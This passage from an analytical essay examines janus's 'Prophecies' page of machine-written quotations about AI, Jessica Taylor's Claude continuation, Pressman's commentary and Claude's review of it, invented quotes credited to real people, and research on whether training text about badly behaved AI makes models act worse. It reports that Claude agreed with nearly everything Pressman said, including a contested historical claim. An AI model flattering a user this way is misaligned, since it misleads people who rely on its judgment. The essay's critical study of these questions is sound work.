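Mu absorbs its critic much as the AI in the entry under Dijkstra's name proposes to absorb everyone. Milder mergers of person and machine appear throughout the entries for these years. In a 2024 entry under the name of the researcher David Dalrymple, a popular party guest uses an implant that suggests anecdotes, and remarks that he is always impersonating the AI while it impersonates him. In another entry, where the merging sounds more like a relief than a threat, a blocked writer finds beautiful machine-written stories under his own name and decides that their author is a fictional version of himself.

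The other recurring idea is that fiction alters the world. The entry under Bruce Sterling's name describes a billion amateurs creating the future by writing about it. In "The Dreaming", which closes the page, physics has turned into a story. A less fantastical passage, attributed to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, describes how people and AI systems both produce text, later systems learn from it, and people who know this start writing with those systems in mind.

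Developers do train models on large parts of the web, which include stories about AI. In a discussion on LessWrong, someone predicted a "spirit-haunted world" in which people who understood stories could get powerful AIs to treat them as protagonists, and suggested writing many stories about kind AIs to improve the odds. janus apparently replied with a link to "Prophecies" and the Muehlhauser passage, describing the page as a science fiction story and crossing out "written" in favour of "scryed". But the passage also treats all of human evolution as the training of a future AI, and nothing about learning from web text supports that.

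### The entries and what happened

All the exact dates in these entries have now passed. In the entry for 13 August 2026, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and IBM vanish, and their web addresses lead to pages that read "Hold Still". None of this happened. In the first Mu entry, MIRI succeeds by focusing more narrowly on mathematics, but in January 2024 the real institute announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research.

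The other entries are harder to score. Musk didn't tweet that intellectual property is slavery, but in April 2025 Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey posted "delete all IP law" and Musk replied "I agree". A generous reader could count that as a correct prediction, although it happened a year early and the slogan was Dorsey's. That would still leave out the rest of the entry, in which Musk meets Chinese officials and gives up making AI weapons.

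The 2023 entry under Honigsbaum's name, in which machines flood the world with text and falsify historical records, looks better, but plenty of people had the same fear. Matthew Kirschenbaum warned of ever-growing streams of machine-written text in an *Atlantic* essay of 8 March 2023. According to Electronic Book Review, the essay grew out of a Twitter thread on the "textpocalypse", where others had shared dark visions of their own.

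The clearest forecast is in "Talking To Eliza", a 2024 dialogue. A person asks an AI how long it will be before AIs can teach themselves to improve much faster, and the AI gives a median of 2.7 years. That would be between September 2026 and September 2027, depending on when in 2024 the count starts.

It is still hard to say what would count as success, because "much faster" could mean twice as fast or a thousand times as fast. No single outcome could have proved even the median wrong, because a median puts half the probability before a date and half after it. Most of the other entries contain even less of a forecast, and with about 45 of them to choose from, a reader looking back will naturally remember any that seem to fit.

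janus's selection would weaken the evidence even if the date turned out to be right. Suppose a quarter of the model's answers to the question about timing were under three years, and janus looked at eight. The chance of seeing at least one such answer would be 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Someone who already expected rapid progress would probably find it more convincing than an answer of forty years, and keep it. The figure of 2.7 years would then reflect janus's expectations at least as much as anything the model had learned.

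## How readers have used and criticised it

Few people have published a response to "Prophecies", and most who have belong to the same small community as janus. They write on LessWrong, and janus quotes one of them, John David Pressman, on the page. So their responses are a poor guide to what an ordinary reader would make of the page.

### Taylor's continuation

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, the institute where the Mu story is set, gave Claude Opus the entries up to 2022 and asked for more quotes from 2023 onwards. She told it to continue each time it stopped, and published the whole run with her comments on each passage. Because janus had chosen among branches, Taylor's uncurated text is better evidence of what the model does with such a prompt.

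At the start of the run, AI is a reflection of humanity, and people hand over more and more of their decisions to it. In one passage Claude writes as itself and claims to have an inner life. Later the AIs join into a hive mind, and a Herald urges people to give up their separate selves. Someone called Wintermute, a name from the *Neuromancer* entry in the prompt, teaches rebels to exploit the hive mind's glitches, but this only helps the hive mind absorb them. By the end the story has reached other galaxies, where a worm made of pure information infects superintelligent minds. When Taylor asked for more, Claude remarked on how dark the text had become and refused.

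Taylor suspected that the refusal came from Anthropic's later training, which seems right. A base model would not have refused, because one dark entry makes another more likely.

She judged the passages as she would judge a human futurist such as Ray Kurzweil. She found it realistic that people would hand decisions to AI, since they tend to think of it as objective. She didn't believe in the worm, because light takes so long to cross between galaxies that fast minds would have plenty of time to fix a weakness like that before they spread so far. Her main complaint was that the metaphysics wasn't weird enough. The void, the loss of the ego and the oneness of everything are all old human ideas, as one might expect from a model that learned from human text.

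Some commenters were less patient. One said that Claude wrote like a bright person who had read a huge amount of science fiction and then taken a lot of drugs, and that it would be a mistake to treat the result as a forecast. Another suspected that Claude had made the future fit the pattern of a typical story. A third started skimming around the year 2044 and gave up. Taylor replied that correcting such ideas can lead to good futurism, but this is also true of most bad futurism.

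The first of these commenters also thought that Claude was brilliant at metaphor and terrible at continuity. A model can evidently supply images like hive minds and voids without a curator. The Mu entries keep the same AI, the same institute and some of the same people over thousands of words, and if the commenter is right, that continuity probably owes more to janus's choices than the imagery does.

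### How much one run can show

Taylor thought Claude had leanings of its own, which showed in how the text changed as the run went on. A single run can't tell us how common such a change is. If n runs all take the same turn, the usual 95% lower limit on the true rate is

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower limit on the rate is 5% for one run, so nearly any rate would fit, whereas it would be 86% for 20 runs. These limits hold only if Taylor would have published a dull run.

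The lack of a comparison prompt is a bigger problem. The entries up to 2022 include Nick Land on an intelligence lurking in the future and LaMDA's supposed speech about its scattered selves. A list that runs from Ovid to LaMDA already points toward an ending about gods. To separate the prompt's influence from the model's, someone could give Claude a list in the same format about the history of bread and ask it to continue it just as far. If that continuation also ended in the void, Claude's own leanings would be the better explanation.

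In an earlier post, *Is Claude a mystic?*, Taylor had tried something a little like this. She had Claude Opus simulate a text adventure called "Banana Quest", and the story drifted towards the fabric of reality and a cosmic dance of creation and destruction. But she typed the player's moves and published only selected parts. She admitted that the evidence for a consistent tendency wasn't especially convincing.

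Anthropic later produced much better evidence about a newer model. For its system card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), the company let two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other with almost no instructions. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of these 30-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average. Most of the conversations moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state and said it hadn't trained the model to behave this way. Even in tests where the model had a specific task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

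Claude models probably have a tendency of this kind, and Taylor noticed it early. One of her readers suggested that it arises because training steers models away from sex and violence, which leaves mostly the technobabble and spirituality of science fiction. Another objected that Claude Opus was willing to write about sex. Feedback is a simpler contributing cause. Two copies of an agreeable assistant will encourage each other's enthusiasms, and in Taylor's run each passage became part of the prompt for the next.

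The mood was quite different, though, since Opus 4 ended in bliss and Taylor's run ended with a worm. The evidence is very weak, but most likely the spirituality came from Claude's training and the dread came from janus's list.

### Pressman's commentary and Claude's review

Pressman posted Claude Opus 4's review of his *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* on LessWrong because the site's formatting couldn't handle parts of the essay. "Turing Apocrypha" is almost certainly another name for "Prophecies" or for a version of it. The review credits the work to janus and quotes the Dijkstra entry and the Mu log word for word. Some of its other quotations, such as "a marionette woven from dead code", aren't in the archived copy, so Pressman must also have used another version or other machine-written texts.

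The review mixes Pressman's claims with Claude's praise for them, and the two deserve separate treatment. One of Pressman's claims is that language models change our picture of reality "on the level of quantum mechanics", because people had agreed that words only point to meanings and then a machine learned to understand from words alone. But there was never such a consensus. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you shall know a word by the company it keeps, and others had worked on the same idea before him.

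Pressman also holds that a model becomes more self-aware as a text gets longer, because it starts to notice its own influence on what it is reading. This is partly right, since a longer text gives more evidence of whether a machine wrote it. As an illustration, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a machine wrote the text, and a machine would be twice as likely as a person to write each page. After ten pages the odds are about even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. After twenty they are about 1,000 to 1. A good predictor should use this evidence, because machines and people continue a text differently.

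But that is an inference about the text, and it doesn't require any idea of "I", just as a teacher can recognise a machine-written essay without being a machine. The model will only write about this inference if such a remark is also a likely continuation, as it is in a list full of narrators who suspect that they are generated.

His most disturbing claim is that if minds can exchange their internal representations, individuality becomes a "parochial feature" that powerful technologies will optimise away. He connects this with the AI in the Dijkstra entry, which promises that everyone will become part of it. Different neural networks trained on similar data often learn similar representations, which gives his premise some support. His conclusion needs much more evidence, because two people who share a language can exchange thoughts easily and still have different memories and want different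 things. A shared format would make merging easier, but people would still have to want to merge or be unable to refuse.

Pressman is at his best as a literary critic. He reads the last Mu entry as Hegel turned into a horror story. For Hegel, roughly, history is the process by which God's mind comes to exist and know itself. In the entry, a similar process drives every timeline towards one mind, but it destroys the narrator's ability to reason. The reading fits well because the narrator keeps appealing to the logic of history.

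He then compares Mu to the Islamic doctrine that God causes every event directly, a doctrine he blames for ending the golden age of Arabic science. Claude calls the comparison "particularly insightful" and agrees that the doctrine harmed Arabic science in this way. Many historians of science disagree. Al-Ghazali, the doctrine's best-known defender, died in 1111, and some of the finest Islamic astronomy came later. Ibn al-Shatir's planetary models, for example, date from the fourteenth century and closely resemble parts of Copernicus's.

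Claude agrees with nearly everything else too. When Pressman asked what stood out to it "from your perspective as an AI intelligence", it replied that several of the descriptions felt accurate to its own processing. He then showed it the essay that janus excerpts under 2023, on why AI theorists hate language models. Claude decided that the hopeful essay and the horrifying commentary might both be true, so its agreement isn't much evidence for either.

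### What generated text can show about an inner life

Claude writes that it recognises itself in the Mu entries, but it would probably have been almost as likely to write this if nothing in its processing matched them. It learned from a vast amount of human writing about selves and from plenty of fiction about machines waking up. Pressman had also just given it an essay on the subject and asked for its perspective as an AI.

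A model's report about itself is better evidence when someone can check it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of internal activity for a concept, added it to a Claude model while the model was running, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey could tell whether an answer was right because he knew what he had injected. Nobody can make that check on "the static between your neurons firing", one of the phrases in which Claude said it recognised itself. Lindsey's result concerns a model's access to its own states, and does not show whether being in those states feels like anything.

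The names for these behaviours can also mislead. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) applies a complaint from the 1970s to Anthropic's finding. The computer scientist Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of "wishful mnemonics" because they would label some code an "understanding module" and then assume that running it produced understanding. The label "spiritual bliss" carries the same risk, because Anthropic's finding came from counting words.

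### The quarrel over fake quotations

The sharpest criticism of janus's method appeared in the comments on *Language Ex Machina*, an essay that janus made with code-davinci-002, but nearly all of it applies to "Prophecies" too. One reader objected that the essay "is not real". Its links led nowhere and its Feynman quotation was fake, so the reader saw no reason to believe anything else in it, including its story that the ancient Greeks trained a goose to peck at numbers. The reader also complained that the essay's falsehoods were now on the web. An explanation from janus wouldn't have helped, since a model might have written that as well.

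The reader was answering an earlier comment by janus, who had written that several people had called the essay one of the most profound things they had ever read, and that nonsense couldn't have that effect on several intelligent people. But nonsense can have that effect. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, told each of them it was written for them individually, and found that they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A vague text can seem very meaningful to a willing reader, and janus does ask for willing readers, arguing that anyone who gives up on one sentence won't follow the next.

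A better defence would have been that janus took a definite idea from the essay, that much of the world's complexity comes from the random outcomes of quantum measurements. janus later found the same idea in Seth Lloyd's book *Programming the Universe*. The idea was also clear enough for another commenter to argue against it, pointing out that a fully deterministic world can be just as complex. The critic was wrong that nothing in the essay was worth finding, but right that janus should be able to explain a passage when someone asks.

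Neither side quite separated whether a passage makes sense from whether it is true. janus had kept passages that made some kind of sense, but a false story about a goose can make sense too. This may not matter for an argument, since the objection to the Mu theory attributed to Gwern is sound even though Gwern didn't write it. But the value of a quotation in a history of ideas depends on the named person having written it.

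The invented quotations therefore mislead readers most among the entries from before 2023, where there are fewest of them, because readers are at least on guard with the entries for 2026. Of the about 50 entries before 2023, Burgess's and Fadiman's are almost certainly invented, and at least four others are unconfirmed. Someone who picks five of the 50 at random and quotes them without checking has a 19% chance of including an invention if only those two are fake, and a 49% chance if all six are.

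The notice at the top, "some quotes are apocryphal", is true but incomplete. "Apocryphal" usually suggests an old saying attributed to the wrong person, and few readers would take it to mean that a language model wrote half the page. The notice also doesn't identify which half. In *Is Claude a mystic?*, Taylor linked to a set of outputs that janus had selected, apparently this page, and told her readers that the machine-written content began in 2024. The archived copy has invented entries under 2023 and almost certainly under 2020 and 2021. If she was looking at the same version, even a careful reader who had studied the page was wrong about where the machine-written content began.

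### Putting words in living people's mouths

Writers have long invented speeches for real people. Readers of Walter Savage Landor's imaginary conversations between historical figures, or of political satire, know that the words are made up. On "Prophecies", however, the invented quotations have the same form as the real ones, and many of the people credited with the invented ones are alive and write about the same subjects.

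The most fantastic entries are the least likely to hurt anyone, because nobody will believe, for example, that Gwern had nanobots in his brain. A riskier entry appears under the name of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned that people may be unable to control advanced AI. It describes a new mind that will take over the role of the old "world soul", in a calm style that could pass for an academic's. A reader could easily cite it as Yampolskiy's view, and he would then have to prove that he never wrote it.

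janus may not have picked his name, because a base model fills in the credits along with everything else. But janus chose to publish the entry, and could have changed the name in seconds. Plenty of the other entries have made-up authors, such as "Synchronomancer", and are no worse for it. The best defence of the real names is an artistic one. A reader who meets Bruce Sterling or Alastair Reynolds in an unfamiliar future gets a jolt that an invented name wouldn't give.

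That would justify surprising readers, but not leaving them permanently uncertain. janus had already solved this problem in *Language Ex Machina*, where readers can open a hidden note at the start and learn that a model wrote the essay. A similar note on "Prophecies", with a list of the invented entries, would take very little away from the page. Gwern's website hosts the archived copy, which suggests that he isn't much bothered by his own appearances, but we can't infer from this how the others feel about theirs.

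### The page as training data

If developers train later models on "Prophecies", its stories about AI could affect how those models behave. There is good evidence that large amounts of writing about AI can have this effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how many artificial documents about AI went into the training text. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Further training the models to be assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

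A LessWrong discussion of the *implications of predicting the next token* raises the more specific worry that training on machine-written text rewards self-awareness. When people post a model's writing online and developers train a new model on it, the new model has to predict text that something like itself produced. If it can examine its own workings, it can predict that text more easily, and this advantage grows with the share of machine-written text. The incentive is real but may be weak, because a model can also learn the habits of older models from their writing, as it does with Victorian novelists, and that may be easier than introspection.

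In either case, a single page can't have much effect. "Prophecies" is about 30,000 tokens long, or three parts in a billion of a 10-trillion-token training set. Tice and colleagues also used documents that pushed consistently in one direction, while in "Prophecies" Mu tries to save humanity in one entry and swallows its critics in another.

The page could have more influence through a search tool. If an assistant searches for Yampolskiy's views on the world soul and finds his entry, the text goes into its prompt, where a few hundred words can determine the answer. The tool may well return only the matching passage, without the notice at the top of the page.

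The closest thing to evidence that the page has influenced a model comes from Taylor's run. She had left out everything after 2022, including the whole story of Mu, yet Claude credited Wintermute's teachings to a "Mu-Koan". Claude Opus's training data ran to August 2023, so it could have included the page. But the Zen story about "mu" is itself a koan, and was a favourite among programmers long before language models, so Claude probably didn't need the page to come up with the name. A proper test would train two small models on the same data, except that only one would see the page, and count how often each invents an AI called Mu. Nobody seems to have tried this.
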